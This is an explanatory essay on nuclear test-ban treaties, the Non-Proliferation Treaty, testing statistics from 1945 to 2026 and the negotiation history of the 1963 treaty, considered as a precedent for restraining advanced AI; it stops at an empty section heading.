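# Nuclear test bans and the non-proliferation regime as precedents for halting a dual-use technology

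## Nuclear weapons, test explosions and the treaties that limit them

Governments have tried to limit nuclear test explosions through test bans, and the spread of nuclear weapons through the non-proliferation regime, which consists of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together with inspections, export controls, sanctions and promises of military protection. Governments have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but none has openly done so since North Korea in 2017. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials once expected. People who want to halt or slow other technologies, above all advanced artificial intelligence (AI), cite this history as evidence that governments can do it. Nuclear technology is a natural precedent because it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civil and military uses.

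### How the weapons work

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus usually breaks in two and releases two or three more neutrons, any of which can split another nucleus. In a small lump of metal, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, enough neutrons split other nuclei to keep the reaction going.

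If each fission leads to *k* others, the *n*th generation contains *k*ⁿ of them. If *k* is 2, about 81 generations are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235, since 2⁸¹ is roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴. Each generation takes around ten billionths of a second, so the whole process takes less than a millionth of a second. The kilogram releases about as much energy as 18,000 tonnes of TNT, which is called a yield of 18 kilotons. Nearly all the energy comes from the last few generations, when the metal is already hot enough to fly apart, so a designer has to bring the material together quickly and keep it together for those last moments.

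The simpler design, the gun type, uses ordinary explosive to fire one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another, and the two together exceed the critical mass. The United States dropped a bomb of this type on Hiroshima in August 1945 without having tested it. The bomb held about 64 kilograms of uranium, of which less than one kilogram split, and yielded about 15 kilotons.

Plutonium does not work in a gun-type bomb. Reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons spontaneously. These would start the reaction while the two pieces were still coming together, and the device would blow itself apart with little yield. In the implosion design, explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium go off together and squeeze it inward, which is much faster than joining two pieces in a gun. Critical mass falls with the square of density, so a ball at twice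 its normal density needs only a quarter as much material. The shock has to arrive from all sides at almost the same instant, and the American designers were unsure enough of this to explode one device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, the first nuclear test. A bomb of the same design destroyed much of Nagasaki less than four weeks later.

A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, adds a second stage to a fission bomb. X-rays from the fission explosion compress a separate package of fusion fuel, in which heavy forms of hydrogen fuse into helium and release fast neutrons. Those neutrons split more uranium around the fuel. Because fusion fuel has no critical mass, designers can add more of it without risking an accidental explosion, and yields can reach megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT). The design also releases far more energy per kilogram of weapon, so a powerful warhead can fit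 on a missile.

### Why the material is the hard part

The principles behind nuclear weapons have been public for decades, but a state that wants to build one lacks fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Weapon designers generally want uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235, and natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which has the same chemistry and is only about one percent heavier, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by mass, typically by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then has to dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear weapons grantmaking at the funder Longview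 Philanthropy, argued in the magazine Asterisk that these two materials are the limiting factor in building a bomb, so the plants that make them need special scrutiny.

Those plants also have civil uses. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and the centrifuges that produce it can also produce weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium to 4 percent takes more than half of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. Power reactors also produce plutonium. A state with a civil programme can therefore acquire nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly without having built one. According to Robichaud, a state can meet all its treaty obligations while being "a screw's turn" from an assembled bomb.

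For some decades governments regarded even nuclear explosions as dual-use. Soviet and American engineers proposed using nuclear charges to dig canals and release natural gas, and India described its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, as peaceful. A device that moves earth can also destroy a city, and outside observers have little evidence to tell which purpose it is meant for.

### What a test explosion is for

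The most obvious purpose of a test is to find out whether a new design works and to measure its yield. Early designers could not reliably predict either by calculation alone, because the outcome depends on how metals and gases behave at temperatures and pressures that no laboratory of the time could reach.

Designers also tested to make weapons smaller. The bombs of 1945 weighed more than four tonnes each. Getting the same energy or more from a few hundred kilograms meant using less fissile material, thinner layers of explosive and narrower margins for error, and a series of tests showed how far designers could reduce each. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who holds that without tests a newcomer would find it "difficult if not impossible" to develop the high-yield weapons that ballistic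 missiles carry. But a state content with a heavy gun-type bomb delivered by aircraft needs no test, as Hiroshima had shown.

In other tests, armed forces placed ships, buildings, vehicles and electronics near the explosion to learn what blast, heat and radiation would do to them. Laboratories also fired existing weapons to check that ageing had not spoiled them, or that an accident would not produce a nuclear yield. A government can also test for political reasons, to show others that it has the bomb.

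"Nuclear testing" commonly refers to more than explosions. In October 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that some listeners thought he meant explosions and others thought he meant missiles. They added that a different department, the Department of Energy, already tests the weapons all the time by other means. These include subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with high explosive without reaching a self-sustaining chain reaction. The test-ban treaties cover only nuclear explosions, not missile flights, computer simulations or subcritical experiments.

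### The four treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions remain lawful under Article I as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that conducts them (*Test Ban Treaty*, DocsTeach, US National Archives). The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the treaty three weeks after opening talks in Moscow, having failed to agree on a system for verifying each other's compliance.

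The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and now has 191 parties. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 promise not to pass nuclear weapons on to others. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them and to accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) system of accounting and inspections. In return, the treaty affirms a right to civil nuclear technology and commits every party to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, though it sets no deadline.

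The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 US government paper from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, said the treaty ruled out tests of new or existing weapons above a fraction of a megaton, and that both countries had conducted many larger tests in the previous decade. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two governments agreed on stronger verification.

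The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, civil or military, of any size and in any environment. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that prepares the treaty's verification, reported in *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026) that 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by July 2026. The treaty is still not in force because 44 listed states, which had nuclear power or research reactors when negotiators finished the text, must all ratify it, and nine ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

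### Four things "halting" can mean

The claim that the world halted nuclear technology could refer to any of four outcomes, and not all the treaties are meant to achieve the same ones.

Governments can end an activity, as they did when the states that joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) stopped setting off nuclear explosions above ground. The treaty left them free to continue underground. Observers can judge its success by counting explosions.

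They can also end the development of better versions. Such development is measured by what new weapons can do that old ones could not, which is much harder to observe. The drafters of the CTBT expected that ending test explosions would also end this development. The treaty's preamble presents a ban on explosions as a way of "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", and the ratifying states repeated this wording in a 2025 declaration, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). Specialists use "vertical proliferation" to mean the growth and improvement of arsenals in states that already have nuclear weapons.

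The NPT mainly aims to prevent horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new holders. A rule can succeed at this and still fail to limit existing arsenals. In an Asterisk essay, Robichaud credits the regime with limiting horizontal spread, but puts the combined American and Soviet arsenals at 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended.

Finally, a state can give up its nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine handed over the Soviet weapons on their soil in exchange for economic and security assistance. None of these states gave up nuclear technology as a whole, and South Africa and Ukraine kept their power reactors. The NPT encourages civil use, and no treaty has ever been aimed at ending the use of nuclear fission.

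### Moratoriums, treaties in force and norms

A moratorium is a declared pause that a government can end at will. Since the CTBT is not in force, most nuclear-armed states' restraint on underground testing rests on moratoriums. The states behind the 2025 declaration urged governments to maintain them, but stressed that they lack the permanent and legally binding effect of a treaty. For example, Trump announced his October 2025 testing order in a social media post and did not have to notify anyone, whatever kind of testing he intended.

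A treaty in force creates legal duties, but states can escape them. The PTBT and the NPT each let a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The CTBT has a similar clause with six months' notice, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026). The departing government itself decides whether the events are extraordinary. In November 2026, Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A treaty still adds a delay, a duty to give reasons and, often, a right to check on others. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, explained in a CTBTO statement (2026) that the CTBT contains verification mechanisms for small or disputed explosions which nobody can use until it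 enters into force.

The Federation of American Scientists records that from 1976 the American and Soviet governments each announced that they would observe the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, although neither had ratified it. For fourteen years the limit rested on these parallel promises, because the treaty was not binding on either side.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states behave. It doesn't have to be written down or signed, and a government that breaks it risks damage to its reputation and reactions from other states. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly conducted a nuclear test in June 2020, and China called the accusation groundless. Neither country has ratified the CTBT, yet both treated testing as discreditable. Robichaud thinks that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have done more to limit their spread than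 guarantees, controls or sanctions. Norms are hard to measure, however, because outside observers can't tell whether a government refrains from testing out of respect for a norm or because it sees no use in a test.

### The argument from precedent

The case for using this history as a model for other technologies rests on five linked claims, and a person can accept some and reject others. Rhodes, for instance, believes that the PTBT slowed proliferation by making tests more expensive but did little to limit the arms race between the superpowers.

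1. Testing fell. Governments that used to set off dozens of nuclear explosions a year now openly set off none.

2. Treaties and detection helped cause the fall. On this claim governments tested less partly because they had made commitments and expected others to notice a breach. The rival explanations are that they had learned what they needed, that they had found substitutes for explosions, or that the Cold War had ended and taken the demand for new weapons with it.

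3. Ending tests held back weapons. The reasoning is that a design nobody has exploded is a design nobody fully trusts, so that a ban freezes arsenals near the level they had reached. Specialists apply the same logic in reverse when they warn the United States against new tests: Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported their view that other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

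4. Non-proliferation rules slowed the spread of weapons. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. It requires that some states which could have built the bomb, and had reasons to, refrained because of the NPT, inspections, export controls, sanctions or security guarantees.

5. The result carries over to another technology. Robichaud draws this conclusion for AI with some care. He opposes the common assumption that powerful technologies inevitably spread, and he suggests that computing hardware could be a point of control much as fissile material is. The founders of the AI company OpenAI made a similar comparison when they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". For the claim to hold, the features of nuclear technology that made restraint possible must have counterparts in the other technology, or something else must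 do their work.

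## How many tests were carried out, 1945 to 2026

Several organisations publish lists of every known nuclear explosion, so anyone can check the first of the five claims, that testing fell. The most useful year-by-year table is in Fedchenko's *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). It covers 2,058 explosions by eight states, including civil explosions and the two bombs dropped on Japan. The last entry is for 2017, and there have been no known explosions since.

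The figures below come from adding up Fedchenko's yearly numbers. The atmospheric column includes a few underwater tests.

| Period | Explosions | Average per year | Atmospheric | Underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–57 | 184 | 14 | 177 | 7 |
| 1958–61 | 190 | 48 | 163 | 27 |
| 1962 | 178 | 178 | 117 | 61 |
| 1963–90 | 1,461 | 52 | 73 | 1,388 |
| 1991–98 | 39 | 5 | 0 | 39 |
| 1999–2026 | 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 6 |

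The average for 1958–61 is misleading because those years include a long pause. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 116 explosions in 1958, then observed a moratorium from November of that year until September 1961. No country tested in 1959, and only France tested in 1960, with three explosions. After the moratorium broke down, the Soviet Union set off 59 explosions before the end of 1961. Testing peaked in 1962, at about one explosion every two days.

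### Totals and last tests by country

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 85 percent of all explosions. The counts in this table are Fedchenko's, and the dates of the last tests are from *The Nuclear Testing Tally* by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

| Country | Explosions | Last year with an atmospheric test | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | 1963 | 23 September 1992 |
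| Soviet Union | 715 | 1962 | 24 October 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1974 | 27 January 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1958 | 26 November 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1980 | 29 July 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | none | 3 September 2017 |
| India | 3 | none | 13 May 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | none | 30 May 1998 |

From 1962 Britain tested only in Nevada, jointly with the United States, so an American decision to stop testing also stopped British tests. Britain had earlier paused on its own from 1965 to 1974, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997), a reprint of an older SIPRI table.

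### Why the lists disagree

Most differences between the lists are matters of definition. The Arms Control Association counts 2,056 explosions because it leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The official American list, the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), has 1,054 tests. It also omits the two wartime bombs but includes 24 underground tests that Fedchenko lists under Britain.

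Salvoes, in which several devices go off together, are harder to count. Under a 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, underground explosions at a test site count as one test if they occur within a tenth of a second and inside a circle two kilometres across. The Arms Control Association follows this rule and counts Pakistan's five simultaneous explosions of 28 May 1998 as one test. The Department of Energy lists tests as it announced them at the time, so it counts two simultaneous explosions on 23 September 1982 as two. Fedchenko counts about 20 percent of Soviet tests and 6 percent of American tests as salvoes. The largest Soviet salvoes had eight devices. The number of devices exploded is therefore well above 2,058.

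The rule for civil explosions is even looser and allows devices fired up to five seconds apart to count as one test. The 27 tests in the American civil programme used 36 devices.

The totals include some tests that had no nuclear yield. In a safety experiment, engineers destroy a weapon's core with ordinary explosives to find out whether an accident could cause a nuclear explosion. Fedchenko counts the American, Soviet and French safety experiments whatever their yield, but not the British ones. The Department of Energy also lists underground tests that yielded little or nothing, so a failed device counts the same as a successful one.

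Secrecy used to be a larger source of error than any of these. *Testing Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the 1980s, gives 817 known American tests up to the end of 1985. The Department of Energy now lists 951 for the same years, excluding joint tests with Britain. Governments have since published far more, but *Nuclear Explosions 1945-1998* (Bergkvist and Ferm, 2000), one of the lists behind Fedchenko's table, still warned that some of its data could be wrong. The lists also leave out suspected explosions that nobody has confirmed, such as a flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 and the very small tests that the United States has recently alleged. Errors of this size matter for questions about cheating but are too small to change the overall shape of the curve.

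### What changed in 1963

Nuclear testing averaged 71 explosions a year in the 1960s, 55 in the 1970s and 44 in the 1980s. The decline is smaller without 1962, which accounts for a quarter of the 1960s total. There were still 57 explosions in 1984, compared with 60 in 1964.

The apparent effect of the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) on the number of tests depends on which years one compares. The annual total fell by two thirds between 1962 and 1964, but 1962 came straight after a three-year pause in testing. In the eight years before 1963, the three original parties to the treaty set off 474 explosions, 92 of them underground. In the eight years after 1963 they coincidentally set off the same number, all underground. With five years on each side, the parties' total falls by 15 percent, and with ten years it rises by 11 percent. None of these longer comparisons suggests that the treaty greatly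 reduced the number of tests.

The treaty ended the three parties' atmospheric tests, but they set off another 1,199 explosions underground from 1964 onwards. The United States had begun moving its tests underground before the treaty. All ten of its tests in 1961 were underground, as were 57 of the 96 in 1962. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before 1964, so the treaty required it to change much more. Over the same eight-year periods, the American rate rose by about a third after the treaty and the Soviet rate fell by about a third.

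France and China stayed outside the PTBT and set off 69 more atmospheric explosions after 1963. France stopped in 1974 and China in 1980, and both went on testing underground.

The annual total began its lasting decline only after 1987. There were 47 explosions that year, then 40, 28 and 18 in the next three years, and one in 1993. The Soviet Union accounted for most of the decline between 1987 and 1990, going from 23 explosions to one, while the United States went from 14 to eight.

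### What happened to fallout

Test counts depend largely on what governments disclose, but fallout can be measured independently. Scientists paid particular attention to strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission. It has a half-life of about 28 years and behaves chemically like calcium, as the US Environmental Measurements Laboratory (EML) explained, so living things readily absorb it and cows pass it into their milk.

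Strontium-90 in American milk peaked in 1963, after the heavy testing of 1961 and 1962, and then dropped sharply, according to the EPA's *Above-Ground Nuclear Blasts*. It levelled off while other countries continued to test in the atmosphere, and has declined steadily since 1980. Fallout lags testing because large explosions throw debris into the stratosphere, and the debris takes a little over a year on average to come down. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (2000), in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, used a model of this process to work out whose tests the fallout came from. Soviet tests contributed most in the northern hemisphere from 1959 to 1967, and Chinese tests from 1968 to 1988.

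A ban on atmospheric tests could stop new contamination but could not remove what was already on the ground, which declined much more slowly than the amount arriving each year. The worldwide deposit peaked at 460 petabecquerels between 1967 and 1972 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a petabecquerel is 10¹⁵ of them). The committee calculated that decay would reduce it to 250 petabecquerels by 2000.

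The committee's figures also provide a check on the official lists. It estimated that fission in all known atmospheric tests released 189 megatons of energy, and that debris equivalent to about 29 megatons came down near the test sites or in the surrounding region. That leaves 160 megatons' worth to spread around the world. Monitoring stations measured 604 petabecquerels of strontium-90 in global fallout, and each megaton of fission produces about 3.9, so

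604 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 155 megatons.

Allowing for strontium that decayed before it landed brings this to about 160 as well. The agreement is partly luck, since the committee called some of its assumptions about individual bombs "somewhat arbitrary". Still, it makes a large undeclared programme of megaton tests in the atmosphere unlikely. It does not rule out undeclared small explosions or underground ones. Underground tests release negligible fallout when fully contained, according to the United Nations, though some have vented.

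### Each restraint beside the curve

The next table compares the number of explosions before and after each restraint, counting only the states that accepted it.

| Restraint | States | Before | During or after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, November 1958 to September 1961 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 116 in 1958 | 0 in 1959 and 1960; 177 in 1962 |
| PTBT, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | 117 atmospheric and 60 underground in 1962 | 0 atmospheric and 56 underground in 1964 |
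| 150-kiloton limit, from March 1976 | United States, Soviet Union | 41 in 1975 | 44 in 1977 |
| Soviet pause, August 1985 to February 1987 | Soviet Union | 27 in 1984 | 0 in 1986; 23 in 1987 |
| Soviet, then Russian, moratorium from 1991 | Soviet Union, Russia | 1 in 1990 | 0 known |
| French moratorium, April 1992 to September 1995 | France | 6 in 1991 | 0 in 1993 and 1994; 6 in 1995–96 |
| American moratorium from October 1992 | United States | 6 in 1992 | 0 |
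| CTBT, open for signature from September 1996 | Signatories | 3 in 1996 | 0 known |

Three of the moratoriums ended when testing resumed. The two that have lasted began when the states concerned were already testing much less than before. The last Soviet explosion was in October 1990, before the moratorium began in either January 1991 (according to Fedchenko) or October 1991 (according to the Acronym Institute). Neither lasting moratorium is secure, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

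In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, credits the CTBT with ending the era of large-scale testing. But the yearly total had already fallen from 47 to three by the time the treaty opened for signature. Negotiations began in 1994, so the prospect of a treaty may have contributed to the last part of the fall, but it can hardly explain the decline from 1987 to 1990. The treaty more plausibly helped keep the number low. Since it opened for signature, the only known explosions have been ten by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed it.

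A before-and-after comparison cannot settle such questions, because other things change at the same time. American tests, for example, fell from 56 in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature, to 24 in 1971. The treaty sets no limit on testing by the United States, so the timing is not good evidence that it caused the fall. The Soviet fall after 1987 is also hard to attribute to any one cause, because it coincided with the end of the Cold War.

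States also rush to test before a deadline, which makes the "before" figure unusually high. France and China announced during the CTBT negotiations that they needed more final tests, as Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later*. They set off ten explosions between them in 1995 and 1996. The Department of Energy records a series of high-yield American tests in March 1976, the month the 150-kiloton limit took effect. The jump from 55 explosions in 1957 to 116 in 1958, just before the moratorium, may be another example. Tests that a government postpones during a pause can inflate the "after" figure, as probably happened in 1962.

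Comparing the three parties with France and China partly avoids these problems for the PTBT. France and China did not accept the ban and continued to test in the atmosphere over the same years. This contrast is better evidence that the treaty mattered than the fall in the parties' own tests, but it is not conclusive. Both countries were at an earlier stage of weapons development, and the states that joined may have been the ones that could most easily move their tests underground.

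The number of tests is a poor measure of their size. China's 45 tests released 23.4 megatons and France's 210 released 14, according to *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*. A single Soviet explosion in 1961 released 50 megatons. The UN committee estimates that 25 of the 543 atmospheric tests on its list released nearly two thirds of the total energy. 1954 had only 16 explosions but ranks fourth on record by atmospheric yield. Because the count doesn't reflect size, the 150-kiloton limit has no visible effect on it.

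The number of tests is also a poor measure of what designers learned, because a test that proves a new type of warhead counts the same as one that only confirms that an old warhead still works.

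## Why governments agreed to stop testing and to limit the spread of weapons

Test counts show when governments held back but not why, so historians rely on internal papers and negotiators' recollections for the reasons. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) collects 65 declassified American documents on the early talks. It covers American thinking much better than Soviet thinking, because its evidence of Soviet motives is mostly American guesswork or remarks that Soviet officials chose to make.

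### Fallout and the pressure to stop

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its makers expected a yield of eight megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them later died. In a study that May, American military analysts concluded that a bomb of this size would make about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

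The accident made fallout a public issue around the world. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that atmospheric tests harmed health, although its own studies raised concerns about strontium-90 in food. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if testing continued. Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist, replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*).

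The protests worried President Dwight Eisenhower mainly because they hurt America's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in May 1954, arguing that a pause in testing would put pressure on the Soviet Union. Four years later his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the country could lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain if it refused arms control. He asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States".

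Fallout also delayed the tests themselves. In 1956 American testers had to wait up to three weeks for a wind that would carry the debris somewhere acceptable. These delays and public pressure encouraged them to develop underground testing, which gave the public much less to protest about. In September 1957 they carried out the first explosion that kept all its radioactive products below ground.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

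The Soviet government announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a long series of tests nine days earlier, and the Americans were about to start one. Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick, but some of his scientific advisers saw an advantage in a ban. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the United States to lead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, and warned that further tests on both sides would reduce that lead.

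Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva that summer to discuss how to detect violations. They agreed that about 170 control posts could detect most underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin. Lewis Strauss, who had just stepped down as chairman of the AEC, protested. Eisenhower answered that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". He secured Britain's participation by agreeing to give it information on weapon design.

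Analysts at the US State Department thought Soviet leaders saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb with little sacrifice, and as an excuse for refusing weapons to China. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan also believed the Soviets worried about the spread of weapons.

The moratorium continued past its first term, though neither side showed much enthusiasm for it. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but voluntarily kept to the moratorium. By spring 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests, with a temporary pause on those. They left the number of inspections and the length of that pause to a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

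President John Kennedy inherited the pause and the demands to end it. A panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported in the summer of 1961 that there was no urgent technical need to test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, disagreed. Kennedy told his advisers in early August that the country should resume testing "fairly soon", but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem.

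The Soviet Union tested first, on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin. Igor Usatchev, a Soviet diplomat, told an American colleague that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to a more advanced American weapons programme. He said the Soviets had conducted 70 tests and the Americans more than a hundred, though the American figure was actually closer to 200. The American ambassador in Moscow thought the Soviets wanted warheads that needed less fissile material for the same effect. Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume after the third Soviet test, explaining that the Soviets "had spit in our eye three times."

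Both explanations of the Soviet decision are consistent with a government that believed it was behind and could catch up by testing. It set off 59 explosions in four months, which suggests long preparation, so the pause had probably not stopped work on new weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing despite world opinion, which had delayed an American resumption.

### The quarrel over inspections

Throughout these talks the Americans and British wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Both sides changed their figures several times.

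| Date | Yearly inspections the West asked for | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | number left open | none |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to visit one fifth of the unidentified events in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 of them a year. A simple calculation shows why the quota mattered. Suppose a government hides ten tests among 100 such events. Inspectors choose which events to visit at random, and always recognise a test site when they reach one. With three visits, the chance that they miss every test is

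(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) ≈ 0.73.

Three visits would therefore catch the cheat about 27 percent of the time. Seven visits would raise this to 53 percent and 20 visits to 90 percent. A government that hid only one test would have a three percent chance of being caught with three visits and a seven percent chance with seven. Intelligence could have improved these odds by pointing inspectors to the most likely sites. But Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in December 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success.

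Senior American officials accepted some uncertainty. In March 1959 Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, said the president wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence". By early 1963 Kennedy had authorised his negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five inspections, although the formal position was still eight to ten.

A misunderstanding about inspections made agreement harder. In late 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections. He said that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. The episode left Khrushchev feeling "burned", according to James Goodby, who worked on the talks for the State Department and recalled them in an interview published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

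Goodby recalled that the Americans demanded "seven or eight" inspections. They wanted to settle what inspectors would be allowed to do before bargaining over numbers, but the Soviet negotiators refused to discuss procedure. He is also quoted in the interview as saying "we accepted three", but the documents contradict this.

Both governments had reasons for their positions on inspections that had little to do with seismology. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He also suspected the inspectors of being spies, and Eisenhower's officials had indeed valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. A treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the U.S. Senate, and Goodby and most of his colleagues doubted that senators would accept three inspections. Burr and Montford think that other disputes would probably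 have prevented a comprehensive treaty even if the two sides had agreed on a number.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

Leaving out underground tests made inspections unnecessary, because explosions in the air, in space and under water are much easier to detect from a distance. The exemption also suited people who wanted to keep testing. John McCone, then chairman of the AEC, pressed for a treaty of this kind in January 1959. Dulles rejected the idea because he feared Moscow would break off the talks and blame Washington. Two months later, Macmillan objected that continued underground tests would leave a loophole for new nuclear powers. Eisenhower nevertheless proposed a limited ban that April, and the Soviet government refused it.

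In the summer of 1962, Goodby and a younger diplomat, Thomas Pickering, drafted most of the text that became the Partial Test Ban Treaty. That August, the West offered the Soviet Union a choice between this draft and a comprehensive treaty, and the Soviet Union rejected both. Goodby said the 1963 treaty was nearly the same as the draft, so changes in politics must explain why the Soviet Union accepted it a year later.

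The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had alarmed both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. In June 1963 Kennedy called for better relations in a speech at American University and promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. Khrushchev praised the speech, and on 2 July he proposed a ban that excluded underground tests. When American and British negotiators reached Moscow two weeks later, Khrushchev withdrew all his earlier offers on inspection, and the three governments completed the limited treaty within days. Goodby gives Macmillan much of the credit for keeping Kennedy interested in a ban. Goodby may be biased, since he admits that he often sent his own ideas to Kennedy through Macmillan.

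The limited treaty had military attractions. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy in 1962 that an atmospheric ban would let the United States continue testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. The Joint Chiefs supported the finished treaty once Kennedy had accepted their conditions on further testing and better monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

Kennedy also hoped to hold back other countries' nuclear programmes, above all China's. He told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union might join in action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. Kennedy hinted to President Charles de Gaulle that American help could make French atmospheric tests unnecessary, but de Gaulle refused any aid that came with conditions.

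American officials had modest expectations for a test ban. Analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wrote in February 1963 that even a comprehensive ban would not be a significant obstacle to new nuclear powers, though it could make other measures easier. McNamara considered a comprehensive ban necessary but not sufficient for limiting the spread of weapons. Some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that an atmospheric ban would limit the spread at all, but thought it "worth a try".

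The same concern shaped the treaty's exit clause. The United States wanted to be able to leave if China tested a nuclear weapon. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, would not accept a clause that mentioned nuclear explosions, so the negotiators settled on the phrase "extraordinary events".

### What Washington and Moscow wanted from the NPT

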